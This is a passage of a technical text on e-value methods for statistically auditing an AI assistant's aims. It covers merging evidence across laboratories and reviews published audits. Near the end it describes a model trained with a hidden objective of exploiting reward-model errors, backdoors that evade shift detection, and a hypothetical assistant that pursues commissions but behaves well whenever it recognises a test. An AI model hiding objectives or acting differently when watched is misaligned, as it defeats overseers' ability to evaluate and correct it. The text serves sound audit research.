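The mean grows slowly because it corresponds to a betting strategy that never reinvests its winnings. This strategy stakes only 10% of its capital on the second battery and 7% on the third. Vovk and Wang prove that any rule valid for all sequential e-values gives at most as much as some strategy that stakes a fraction of its capital on each battery, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing the fractions.

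Staking everything can be a poor choice even when the e-values tend to be large, because the product varies widely. Suppose the auditor runs ten batteries, each giving an e-value of either 4 or 0.2. If the assistant has the aim, the probability of a 4 is 21%, which gives an expected value of 1. If it lacks the aim, the probability of a 4 is 50%. The table shows how the audit would turn out for an assistant without the aim.

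| Strategy | Merged e-value with five 4s and five 0.2s | Probability of ending at 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.33 | 17% |
| Stake half each time | 7.6 | 38% |
| Mean | 2.1 | 0% |

The product has an expected value of about 1,700 because a few audits have many 4s, but in 62% of audits it ends at 0.33 or less. The best fraction to stake is 46%, which turns the factors of 4 and 0.2 into 2.4 and 0.63. These are exactly the likelihood ratios for the two results (50%/21% and 50%/79%), so staking less corrects for original factors that were too extreme.

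The auditor usually won't know these probabilities. Ramdas and Wang suggest staking the fraction that would have done best on the earlier e-values, up to a cap such as one half. If there is no cap and the e-values are independent and identically distributed when the null is false, the capital eventually grows at the same rate as with the best fraction. But this method stakes nothing on the first battery. With e-values of 8, 5 and 0.5 and a cap of one half, the capital would end at only 2.25, so with three batteries it is simpler to stake half each time.

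Vovk and Wang compare independent e-values to cards lying face down. The auditor may turn them over in any order, choosing the next card and the stake after seeing the previous ones. If the e-values are only sequential, the auditor has to bet on them in the order that makes them sequential.

### Fresh answers and answers counted twice

The auditor may multiply e-values from different batteries if each battery uses fresh answers to new prompts and the assistant carries over no memory between them, even if earlier results guided the choice of prompts. Suppose the stated choices suggest that the assistant is careless when a vendor claims to be in a hurry, and the auditor fills the second battery with hurried vendors. If the aim requires a probability of at least 90% for every prompt, an assistant with the aim meets that requirement for these prompts too, so the second e-value remains valid given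 the first. If the requirement applies only to the average over a range of prompts, the auditor still has to draw the new prompts at random from the whole range.

In both cases, the auditor can use the first battery's results to choose a better bet for the second. This makes the e-values dependent, but they are still sequential, so the auditor may multiply them.

An auditor who counts the same answers twice gets an invalid result. Suppose two graders score the same ten bookings for the travel policy, agree on every one and each report the earlier e-value of 18.4. Their product is 338, but this is just the square of one e-value. For a single choice by an assistant that honours the policy exactly 90% of the time, the e-value is 5 with probability 10% and 5/9 with probability 90%. The expected value of its square is

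0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 25/81 = 2.78.

For ten independent choices, the expected value of the squared e-value is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000. Any non-constant e-value with an expected value of exactly 1 has the same problem, because the expected value of its square is 1 plus its variance. The mean of the two graders' e-values is 18.4, which is correct because the second grader added no evidence. Wang shows that when the e-values are always identical, no valid rule can turn a shared value above 1 into anything larger.

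Repeating the prompts can have the same effect, even if the assistant generates new answers. Suppose it always follows the policy on 90% of the prompts and always violates it on the other 10%. It has the aim on average, but its second answer to any prompt always matches the first on whether it follows the policy. If two batteries share a prompt drawn at random, the two factors for that prompt are equal, and their product again has an expected value of 2.78.

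When batteries partly overlap, the auditor can assign each shared transcript or prompt to one battery in advance, drop it from the others and then multiply the batteries' e-values. If the overlap is hard to trace, averaging the e-values is the safe choice.

### Merge for each aim, then test the list

With several aims and several batteries, the auditor should merge each aim's e-values across the batteries and then apply e-BH to the merged values. For example, if the auditor tests three aims with two batteries at α = 0.1, the e-BH thresholds for one, two and three rejections are 30, 15 and 10.

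| Aim | Battery 1 | Battery 2 | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects personal data | 12 | 5 | 60 | 8.5 |
| Keeps to the budget | 6 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| Avoids overnight connections | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Neither battery leads to a rejection by itself. If the second battery used fresh answers to new prompts, the auditor can multiply the two e-values for each aim, and e-BH rejects the first two aims. If the batteries shared transcripts, the auditor has to average the e-values instead, and e-BH rejects nothing. The condition for multiplying applies only to the relationship between the two e-values for the same aim. Under e-BH, the e-values of different aims may depend on each other in any way, so one transcript can still provide evidence about all three aims.

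Merging the decisions instead of the e-values would discard most of the evidence. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values*, point out that a test at level α is itself an e-value, equal to 1/α if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. At α = 0.05, the e-values of 12 and 5 against the first aim would both become 0. If one of two batteries rejects an aim, the mean of the two coded e-values is 10, half of the 20 needed to reject. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) adds that an average of e-values is always an e-value, while the average of two reject-or-keep decisions can fall between them and so no longer be a decision.

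Running e-BH on each battery and reporting every aim that appears on either list can break the FDR guarantee. Suppose each list always contains ten rejections, nine correct and one false, so that each has an FDR of 10%. The nine correct rejections are likely to be the same on both lists, because the assistant lacks those aims, but the false ones may well differ. In that case, the combined list has eleven rejections, two of them false, and its FDR is 18%.

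Reporting only the aims on both lists isn't safe either. If the two lists have different correct rejections but the same mistake, the mistake is the only aim they share, and the FDR is 100%. This could happen if both batteries shared a misleading prompt and otherwise covered different situations.

The FDR can also rise when there is only one aim and the assistant has it. If two batteries each wrongly reject the aim with probability 10%, independently, at least one of them does so in 19% of audits. With ten batteries, the figure is 65%.

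### Merging p-values instead

An auditor who has exact p-values could merge them, but their mean is not always a valid p-value. Suppose the assistant has the aim and the first p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When it is below 0.1, the second p-value is 0.1 minus the first, and otherwise the two are equal. The second is then also uniformly distributed, so both are valid. But their mean is exactly 0.05 in 10% of audits, and a valid p-value can be 0.05 or lower in at most 5%. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes that twice the mean is a valid p-value however the p-values depend on each other.

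Bonferroni's rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of batteries, is also valid under any dependence. It works better when one battery gives strong evidence and the others give none, while twice the mean p-value works better when all the batteries agree. Vovk and Wang describe families of rules between these extremes and conclude that the general picture appears to be very complicated. To merge e-values, the auditor only has to choose a weight for each battery.

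This simplicity doesn't always make e-values more powerful. Suppose each of three batteries contains ten choices, four of which violate the travel policy. Each battery has a p-value of 0.013 and an e-value of 18.4. If the auditor knows nothing about how the batteries are related, twice the mean p-value is 0.026 and Bonferroni's rule gives 0.038, so the auditor can reject the aim at the 5% level with either rule. The mean e-value is 18.4, just below the 20 needed to reject at that level.

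If the batteries are independent, the auditor can use Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and calculates how often chance alone would produce a product at least as small. This gives a combined p-value of 0.00021. The product of the e-values is about 6,200, and its reciprocal is 0.00016, so the two methods give almost equally strong evidence here.

Vovk and Wang compared Fisher's method for combining p-values with the product of e-values on up to 10,000 simulated normal observations, with a true mean of −0.1 and a null hypothesis of 0. They treated each observation as a separate experiment and took medians over 100 runs. The reciprocal of Fisher's p-value was larger than the product for about the first 2,000 observations, after which the product caught up. This comparison favours Fisher's method, because the reciprocal of a p-value is usually too large to be a valid e-value. When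 they converted Fisher's p-values with a formula that still overstates the evidence somewhat, the product was larger.

Converting p-values to e-values, averaging them and converting back is valid but inefficient. With the calibrator used earlier, three batteries with p-values of 0.013 give a merged p-value of 0.13, whereas doubling the mean p-value gives 0.026. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) calls this conversion a poor procedure. But it also shows that e-values can reproduce any admissible rule for merging p-values if the calibrators and weights are chosen separately for each significance level.

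When the tests of many aims share transcripts, the auditor can apply e-BH directly to merged e-values, but merged p-values need the stricter BY procedure.

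## Several laboratories testing the same system

Suppose four independent laboratories test whether the travel assistant protects the traveller's personal data in at least 90% of the choices where that data is at stake. Their prompts and transcripts are confidential, so each laboratory publishes only an e-value. A coordinator wants to merge the four e-values, preferably while the tests are still running.

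Medical researchers have done something very similar with clinical trials. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials of one treatment, and *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) proposes doing this with e-values. ALL-IN stands for "Anytime Live and Leading INterim". Analysts can update the result at any time, include unfinished trials, and use it to decide whether to start, stop or extend a trial.

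Ter Schure and Grünwald's main example is a COVID-19 vaccine that has to prevent more than 30% of infections. If it prevents exactly 30% and the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size, the next infection occurs in the vaccine group with probability 70/170, or 41%. They bet on a vaccine that prevents 50%, for which the probability is one third. An infection in the vaccine group then multiplies the e-value by 0.81, and one in the placebo group multiplies it by 1.13. The Pfizer/BioNTech trial had 8 infections in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an e-value of about 118 million. CureVac's trial had 83 in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group, which gives only 1.84. Researchers could still carry it forward into another trial of that vaccine.

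Analysts combine trials of the same treatment by multiplying the trials' e-values. Each trial can have its own stopping rule and its own bet. Investigators can base the bet on the results of completed trials if they fix it before collecting new data.

The decision to start a trial may also depend on earlier results. As ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues explain in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (2026), this biases a conventional meta-analysis even if nobody hides any data, because a false positive attracts further trials and the meta-analysis then includes it. The product of e-values remains valid, because the trials' e-values are sequential in the sense of the last section. So a fifth laboratory could decide to test the assistant because the first four had published worrying results, as long as it collected new data.

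### The BCG trials

*Bacillus Calmette-Guérin vaccine to reduce COVID-19 infections and hospitalisations in healthcare workers* (ter Schure, Ly and colleagues, 2022) reports the first use of the method, on BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine that researchers hoped would protect healthcare workers against COVID-19. The team found 20 trial protocols and included six trials, with 4,433 participants, in the main analysis. Before anyone knew the results, a steering committee chose the smallest effect worth finding, a 20% reduction in the risk of infection, and set the e-value threshold at 400. It also decided which trials to include, after outside reviewers had assessed their protocols for bias.

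| Trial | Infections | E-value against "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 206 | 1.884 |
| South Africa | 172 | 0.097 |
| United States | 31 | 0.472 |
| Denmark | 63 | 0.274 |
| Hungary | 3 | 0.954 |
| Brazil | 20 | 1.053 |
| All six (product) | 495 | 0.024 |

There were 251 infections among participants who received BCG and 244 among the others. The estimated hazard ratio (the infection rate with BCG divided by the rate without it) was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.35. This interval stays valid however often the analysts update it. A later conventional meta-analysis of nine trials, *The Impact of Bacillus Calmette-Guérin (BCG) Revaccination on COVID-19 Infection*, also found no protection.

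The 2026 commentary by ter Schure and colleagues claims that two unfinished trials had already shown by the end of 2020 that BCG had no relevant benefit. That claim may be too strong, because their interval for seven completed trials runs from 0.76 to 1.27, which includes the committee's 0.8.

The interim results never influenced a decision about a trial. Legal and funding restrictions delayed the transfer of participants' records, and some trials joined only after they had finished. In the 2022 report, ter Schure and colleagues suggest that sharing summary data might have been faster but would have made errors harder to find. Laboratories that publish only e-values would face the same trade-off.

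### Stopping on the combined record

If each laboratory stops according to its own record and reports its final value, the coordinator receives ordinary e-values and can always average them. If the coordinator instead watches all four laboratories and tells them when to stop, the final values may not be e-values. As with e-processes for different aims, each laboratory's e-process may be valid only when the decision to stop depends on its own record alone.

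Wang and colleagues show that if the laboratories' records are independent, an e-process that is valid on one laboratory's record is also valid on the combined record. The records should be close to independent if the laboratories write their own prompts and start every test with an empty context, and the developer leaves the assistant unchanged.

Sharing prompts can break the independence. If two laboratories work through the same list and one is a prompt ahead, its results help the coordinator predict the other's, as in the earlier coin example where one record ran a toss ahead.

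Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, study this problem for several e-processes that test one hypothesis. In their main example, the null is that high-volatility days on a financial market occur independently and at a constant rate. One e-process uses the daily record and is good at detecting dependence between consecutive days. The other uses only a series of scores computed from that record and is good at detecting sudden changes in the rate.

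They simulated data for which the null was true and stopped the first time five calm days occurred in a row. Over 10,000 simulations, the first e-process averaged 0.25 when stopped, and the second averaged 1.39. The second was not valid for this stopping rule because the rule used the daily record and not just the scores.

Choe and Ramdas solve this by applying an adjuster to the running maximum of each e-process built on a narrower record, and then averaging the results. In the simulation, adjusting the second e-process reduced its average from 1.39 to 0.60. They also prove that, in a formal sense, adjusters are necessary for making arbitrary e-processes valid on a fuller record. The loss of evidence can be large. In another simulation, where the rate changed for a short period, the second e-process reached about 10,000 by itself, but the combined one reached only about 100.

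A coordinator who needs only a single decision at a fixed level can reject the aim with less evidence. By Ville's inequality, if the assistant has the aim, the probability that a laboratory's e-process ever reaches 80 is at most 1/80, whatever information anyone uses to decide when to stop. For four laboratories, these probabilities add up to at most 5%, so the coordinator can reject the aim at the 5% level as soon as any of the four e-processes reaches 80. If only one laboratory finds evidence, the adjusted average would require that laboratory's e-process to peak at roughly 6,000. But the adjusted average is itself an e-value, so the coordinator can use it in e-BH or merge it with later results.

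### Unpublished e-values

Laboratories that find no violations may be less likely to publish than those that find some. The coordinator might count a missing e-value as 1, which represents no evidence. This is correct if the laboratory dropped out before seeing any results, but not if it had already seen its e-value.

Suppose the assistant has the aim and a laboratory's e-value is E. The coordinator counts either E or 1, and neither is more than E + 1, so the expected value of the number counted is at most 2. It can come very close to 2. If E is 20 with probability 5% and otherwise 0, and the laboratory publishes only the 20, the expected value is

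0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95.

This also happens with less extreme e-values. In the travel policy test with ten choices, a laboratory that publishes only e-values above 1 raises their expected value to 1.88.

Selective publication inflates false rejections more when e-values are multiplied than when they are averaged. Suppose four laboratories have independent e-values that are each either 20 or 0, they publish only the 20s, and the coordinator counts missing values as 1. The product then reaches 20 whenever at least one laboratory has a 20. This happens in 18.5% of audits, although the coordinator meant to limit false rejections to 5%. The mean of the four values has an expected value below 2, so with a threshold of 20 the probability of a false rejection stays below 10%. In the BCG analysis, if only the trials with e-values above 1 had reported them and the analysts had counted the others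 as 1, the product would have been 1.98 instead of 0.024.

The coordinator can prevent this by fixing the list of laboratories and their weights before testing starts, and counting any value still missing at the deadline as 0. This can't overstate the evidence, because no e-value is below 0. In a plain product, though, one missing value would make the result 0, whatever the other laboratories found. Staking half the capital on each laboratory avoids this, because an e-value of E then contributes a factor of (1 + E)/2 and a missing one contributes 1/2.

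For example, if three laboratories report e-values of 12, 9 and 2 and the fourth reports nothing, the merged e-value is 6.5 × 5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 24.4. If the fourth had reported 0.4, the merged e-value would have been 34.1. A laboratory that wants the aim rejected therefore gains nothing by hiding a weak result.

A laboratory with ties to the developer might have the opposite motive and hide a large e-value. Hiding it doesn't increase the risk of a false rejection, but it can prevent a correct one, and no choice of weights can recover the missing evidence. The laboratories need to agree in advance to publish every result, and an outside party should hold copies of their records.

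The laboratories should also report the last value of each e-process, not the highest, because averaging the maxima can push the probability of a false rejection above the chosen level, as the earlier example by Tavyrikov and colleagues shows.

### Different versions and different definitions

Two laboratories may test different versions of the assistant without realising it, because developers often update a model without changing its name. Suppose the e-values against the data protection aim are 8 for the older version and 12 for the newer one, from independent tests. What the coordinator can conclude depends on the claim they want to rule out:

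| Claim to rule out | Valid e-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions have the aim | product | 96 |
| The newer version has the aim | its own e-value | 12 |
| At least one version has the aim | the smaller e-value | 8 |

The smaller e-value is valid for the last claim because it can't exceed the e-value of whichever version has the aim. At the 5% level, the coordinator can say only that at least one version lacks the aim. Ter Schure and Grünwald's product has the same limitation because it tests a "global null" of no effect in any trial, and strong results from a single trial can be enough to reject that.

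Laboratories may also define a violation differently. One may count any disclosure of personal data, while another counts only disclosure of passport numbers. An assistant that withholds all personal data in at least 90% of choices also withholds passport numbers in at least 90% of them. If both aims concern the same choices, an e-value against the passport aim is therefore also valid against the stricter aim, but one against the stricter aim may not be valid against the passport aim.

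The BCG team dealt with this by agreeing on a definition of infection and leaving one trial out of the main analysis because it relied mostly on antibody tests. It also excluded trials in elderly people, in case BCG helped one group and harmed the other. In that case, evidence from one group could have cancelled out evidence from the other when the e-values were multiplied.

AI companies have carried out joint evaluations, but the results cannot be merged this way. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the findings. OpenAI's tests covered areas such as conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and hallucination, while Anthropic's covered areas such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. The reports give rates and average scores rather than e-values against a shared hypothesis.

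To merge such results, the companies would have had to test the same version of a model against the same precisely stated aim, such as refusing a defined kind of request at least 90% of the time. They would also have had to fix their bets in advance and record every outcome. If the aim was an average over a range of requests, they would have had to draw the requests at random from that range. Safety testers often search for prompts that make a model misbehave, which is a good way to find problems but doesn't show how often they occur across the range.

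### What the laboratories lose by sharing only summaries

Publishing e-values instead of transcripts sometimes loses nothing. Suppose two laboratories use the same fixed bet, and one finds four violations in ten choices while the other finds three in ten. Their e-values are 18.4 and 2.04, and the product is 37.5. A single laboratory with all twenty choices and seven violations would have obtained the same e-value.

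Summarising many kinds of behaviour in a single number loses evidence. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2023) analyses m trials that each measure the same d quantities with normally distributed noise. The null is that all d true values are zero, and the alternative doesn't specify which ones differ from zero or in which direction. Each trial reports one number, such as a p-value or an e-value. The analysis requires that small changes in these numbers can't change the combined result much, because otherwise a trial could encode its whole dataset in the decimals of one number.

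If each trial has n observations, the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect, measured as the sum of the squared true values, is proportional to

- √d/n with one trial,
- √d/(mn) with the pooled data of all m trials,
- √d/(√m × n) with one number from each trial, if m is small compared with d².

With four laboratories and forty aims, pooling the data would reduce the smallest detectable effect to a quarter of what one laboratory could detect, while combining summaries would reduce it only to half. These figures are rough because the theory omits constant factors, which can matter with so few laboratories.

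If the number of trials m is larger than about d², the test that is best for each trial alone is no longer the best one to combine across trials. It is better to divide the d quantities among the laboratories and have each laboratory report the direction of its result as well as its size. For forty aims, the threshold is about 1,600 laboratories. With only one quantity, combining summaries need not lose more than constant factors.

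Vuursteen and colleagues' result applies to laboratories that publish one overall number. A laboratory can avoid much of the loss by publishing a separate e-value for each aim, which the coordinator needs for e-BH anyway.

Each laboratory should also publish the number of choices and violations behind each e-value. If the first laboratory finds that the assistant protects the data in about 80% of choices, the next one can set its bet to q = 0.8 instead of q = 0.5, since a bet at 0.5 loses against such an assistant. The coordinator can also use the counts to check the arithmetic, but only someone with the transcripts can check whether the laboratory graded the choices correctly.

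### A protocol for several laboratories

E-values are not always the best choice for a joint audit. In their 2026 commentary, ter Schure and colleagues give the example of five mpox trials that started independently of one another's results and were unlikely to have successors. A conventional analysis was valid there, and ALL-IN would only have widened the confidence intervals. The same applies to four laboratories that each plan a fixed number of tests and do not intend to add more. The protocol below is for audits that may grow or stop early. It combines the BCG procedures with the results above and is not a published standard.

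1. **Fix the system.** The developer names the exact version, settings and tools, and keeps them unchanged during the audit. An update creates a new system with its own hypotheses.
2. **Define the aims.** The laboratories agree on what counts as a violation, the required rate, and whether it applies to every prompt or to an average over a stated range. Outside reviewers check each laboratory's plan before there are any results.
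3. **Register the analysis.** The coordinator publishes the list of laboratories, the reporting deadlines, the error rate and its level, and the merging rule. Staking half on each laboratory is a reasonable default if their data will be independent. Each laboratory registers its bets, or a rule for updating them from earlier data.
4. **Keep the records independent.** Each laboratory uses its own prompts and starts every test with an empty context. If the laboratories can't avoid shared prompts, they stop according to their own records and the coordinator averages the e-values.
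5. **Control access to interim results.** The BCG team opened its dashboard only when three trials were ready, because with two, each could have worked out the other's e-value from the product. According to CWI's *ALL-IN-META-BCG-CORONA Working Instruction V2* (2022), the people who uploaded the data at first saw only the merged e-value and that of their own trial. Later the trials agreed unanimously to let them see every trial's contribution.
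6. **Report everything.** By each deadline, every laboratory publishes its current e-value for every aim, with the numbers of choices and violations. The coordinator counts a missing e-value as 0, and an outside party keeps a copy of the transcripts in case of a dispute.
7. **Merge, then test.** The coordinator merges the e-values for each aim across laboratories and applies e-BH to the merged values. If the coordinator chose when to stop by looking at dependent records, each laboratory's running maximum needs an adjuster before the coordinator averages them.
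8. **Publish the parts with the whole.** The final report gives each laboratory's e-values next to the merged ones, so that readers can see whether a rejection depends on a single laboratory.

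## Published statistical audits of AI behaviour

At least two published studies have used e-values to audit AI systems, though neither tests a list of goals. One looks for kinds of input that a system handles badly, and the other checks whether a model's behaviour has changed. Each audit involves only one or two hypotheses and limits the probability of a false rejection, so neither study uses e-BH or any other FDR control.

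### Searching for a failure mode

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who choose each test case after seeing the earlier results. The auditor scores every answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A failure mode is a subgroup of inputs with an average score below a threshold q. The subgroup must also be large enough to matter, which in their experiments means at least 5% of all inputs. They test two null hypotheses:

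- **The model's null:** no failure mode exists.
- **The auditor's null:** the auditor's search will find a failure mode. By case m at the latest, every subgroup it selects from then on is a failure mode.

The system has a failure mode if the auditor rejects the model's null, and it has passed this particular audit if the auditor rejects the auditor's null.

The model's null is stricter than a claim about an average. The assistant described earlier kept to the policy on 90% of trips on average, but on only 75% of long ones. It violates the model's null with q = 0.9 because long trips are a common subgroup. An auditor who worries that a good average may hide bad behaviour in common situations could state partial aims in this form.

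To test the model's null, the auditor picks a subgroup based on past results and draws a case from it at random. If the null is true, the answer is correct with probability at least q, so the same kind of bet used in the travel policy test works here. With q = 0.85 and a bet of 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the e-value by 0.5/0.15, or 3.33, and a correct one by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. As with aims defined as averages, the draw has to be random, because an auditor who picks the hardest cases by hand could reject a true null.

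A search often begins with cases that reveal nothing, and the losses on those cases remain in the product that forms the e-value. Suppose the system answers 17 of the first 20 cases correctly, and the auditor then finds a subgroup in which half the answers are wrong and tests 20 cases from it. The e-value over all 40 cases is only 3.8, although the last 20 alone would have given 840. Zhou and colleagues address this by spreading the stake over possible starting points for the bet. With a fortieth of the stake on each of 40 starting points, the bet that begins at case 21 contributes 840/40 = 21, which is enough to reject at the 5% level.

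A test of the auditor's null isn't useful before case m, because a search that will succeed at case m can produce the same record until then as one that will never succeed. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test has power of at most α before that point. They therefore start a second e-process at case m, which bets on high scores. With a bet of 0.95 against q = 0.85, a correct answer multiplies the e-value by 1.12 and a wrong one divides it by 3, so passing the audit takes at least 27 correct answers from case m onwards.

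At most one of the two nulls is true, because a search cannot find a failure mode if none exists. Neither test therefore needs a correction for the other, and a threshold of 20 for each keeps the FWER at or below 5%, as with rival goals.

However, both nulls can be false when the system has a failure mode that the search does not find. The system may then pass the audit without any statistical error. Zhou and colleagues show that the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit, but only if the search is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists. They warn against claiming that a system is robust in general after an audit by a weak auditor.

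### Experiments on science questions and clinical notes

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated whether each answer was correct. In three of the four conditions, the system did badly on chemistry, with accuracy of 25–40% in the worst and 60–77% in the mildest. The fourth had no failure mode. They ran each condition 100 times, with up to 250 cases per run and q = 0.85.

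When there was no failure mode, none of the methods reported one. A hundred runs without a false report are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The check was also lenient, because chemistry accuracy in this condition was 92–96%. A harder check would have set every group's accuracy to exactly 85%, where false reports are most likely.

Adaptive searches found failure modes much more often than searches with a fixed plan, which often passed a system that had one. The most powerful method spread its stake over starting points and adjusted its bets based on earlier results.

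Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. This speed depends on knowing the failure mode from the start, as the auditor did for the figure of 15 to 25 cases. It also depends on how bad the failure mode is. With the best bet against q = 0.85, the e-value typically reaches 20 after about 16 cases if the subgroup's accuracy is 60%, and after about 89 if it is 75%.

In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a real system that uses a language model to extract information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. Its output matched their annotations 88% of the time overall, with a range of 58% to 100% across categories. They set q to 0.83, and 11 categories fell below it. The adaptive search learned to concentrate on these weak categories. Because the model's null was false, the experiment measured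 power, not the rate of false rejections.

Rejecting the model's null doesn't identify the failure mode. An auditor who wants to name the weak categories could test 28 hypotheses of the form "accuracy in this category is at least 83%" with e-BH. This suits the data, because all 28 e-values would come from the same notes. The table shows the four weakest categories. (These calculations are not in the published study. They assume that the notes are a random sample, and they use the constant bet that would have done best in hindsight.)

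| Category | Correct out of 81 | e-value | Threshold at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prioritisation | 47 | 1.1 million | 280 |
| Patient contacts | 55 | 240 | 140 |
| Social work consult | 56 | 107 | 93 |
| Minimal contacts | 62 | 3.0 | 70 |

Even with these favourable bets, e-BH would reject only three of the 28 hypotheses. The auditor would need roughly 300 notes to add the fourth category at its observed accuracy.

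### Detecting a change in behaviour

A regulator who has certified a model may want to know whether the developer has since altered it. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) send the same prompts to the original model and the current one. A scoring function rates each response from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions of scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

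The bet comes from a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart. For each new prompt, the e-value is multiplied by

(1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(current model's score)) / e^ε.

The values of φ lie strictly between −½ and ½, so this factor is always positive. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average gap in φ that any permitted network could produce. If the null is true, the average gap is at most ε, so the factor's expected value is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε. This never exceeds 1, so the product is an e-process and the auditor can stop at any time.

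A larger tolerance makes real changes harder to detect. Over 100 prompts, the division by e^ε reduces the e-value by a factor of 1.46 when ε = 0.0038 and by a factor of 148 when ε = 0.05.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten corrupted versions of each. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more. In a test of translation quality, the method distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya was the better translator, so a rejection shows only that behaviour differs, which can mean an improvement.

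To measure false positives, they compared each original model with itself 24 times, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. They also applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, after every batch of 25 prompts without any correction.

| Model | Betting test | Repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
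| Gemma | 0% | 8.3% |

Richter and colleagues conclude that repeating the standard test inflated its error rate for two of the three models. Theory predicts such inflation, but these figures are weak evidence of it. A rate of 8.3% means two false positives in 24 runs, and a test with a true error rate of 5% would produce at least two 34% of the time. The proof establishes that the betting test's error rate is below 5%, which the test's low figures here could not do with so few runs. Comparing ten corrupted versions with themselves gives somewhat better empirical evidence, with about two false positives in 240 runs.

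For a version of Llama 3 trained on several unrelated tasks, the test wrongly rejected the null in 3 of 24 runs (12.5%) at two positive values of the tolerance ε. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false positives. The probability of three or more is 11.6%, so chance could reasonably explain the high rate, especially as they tried many settings.

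The rejections may also have been correct. The null is true only if the tolerance ε is at least as large as the real distance between the models, which Richter and colleagues had to estimate. In a separate check, their estimates for two heavily altered models kept rising as they added data, until they had used the whole dataset. If the estimate for this version was also too low, the real distance was greater than ε.

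Each run of the test limits the probability of error for only one hypothesis. For several behaviours with separate tolerances, Richter and colleagues suggest running parallel tests on the same data with a correction such as Bonferroni's. With ten behaviours at the 5% level, each e-value would have to reach 200. An auditor willing to control the false discovery rate instead could use e-BH, which would lower the threshold to 200/k for k rejections and require only the e-value for each behaviour.

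The test could help the laboratories in a joint audit check that the developer has left the assistant unchanged, but it does not identify which goal a system has. Richter and colleagues note that the test isn't designed to detect very isolated changes, such as a backdoor, which alters behaviour only when a particular trigger appears.

### Studies of goals

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to testing a goal hypothesis. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid towards a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible route. To turn this comparison into a goal hypothesis, an auditor would have to allow for mistakes, because the optimal policy assigns zero probability to every wasteful move.

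They also checked whether the agent did equally well after they reflected, rotated or transposed the grid or swapped the start and the goal. For each of the four changes, they compared several measures of performance using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results, and found no significant differences. With no rejections, there were no false ones, so the main risk is that the tests missed a real difference.

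In another set of grids, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key. The agent picked it up in 67% of runs. An auditor might test whether the agent is indifferent to keys, but 50% may be the wrong rate for the null, since the agent could prefer that route for another reason. Arghal and colleagues also ran the agent on matching grids without the key, so the auditor could count how often it took the same route there and test whether the key changed that rate.

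In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three found the objective, using methods that included trying to provoke revealing behaviour, analysing the training data and interpreting the model's internal activity. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

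The teams could propose and drop explanations during the audit. The main result is the number of teams that succeeded, and the study doesn't seem to have counted how often a team wrongly discarded a correct explanation. Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate of such audits precisely. Even if the teams had worked under equal conditions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%.

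Audits with a planted objective are well suited to measuring false rejections, because the organisers know which goal is true. Each team would have to write down every candidate with a behaviour model and a bet, then test it on new answers from the audited model. Only one overall objective can be true, so the team could reject each one at a threshold of 20. Single habits that the training might have produced are partial aims, which a team could test with e-LOND as the ideas arrive or with e-BH on a fixed list. With 50 habits and α = 0.1, the e-BH threshold would be 500/k.

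The organisers would also need many more audits. To show with 95% confidence that teams wrongly eliminate the true objective less than 5% of the time, they would need 59 independent audits with no wrong eliminations.

E-values from behaviour would not have replaced the teams' methods. A training document that describes the planted habit can be very strong evidence, but a behaviour model does not give the probability of finding such a document. A team could use documents to propose candidate hypotheses and e-values to test them.

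### Systems that recognise a test

Suppose the travel assistant seeks the highest commission, but books the cheapest flight whenever it recognises a test. If fares and commissions are unrelated, the e-value against "highest commission" typically reaches 20 after about five test bookings, so the auditor rejects the assistant's actual goal. The 5% limit on false rejections doesn't prevent this, because it holds only if the assistant pursues the commission during the tests. More tests of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

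Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this concern into a formal argument with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system can respond to a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.
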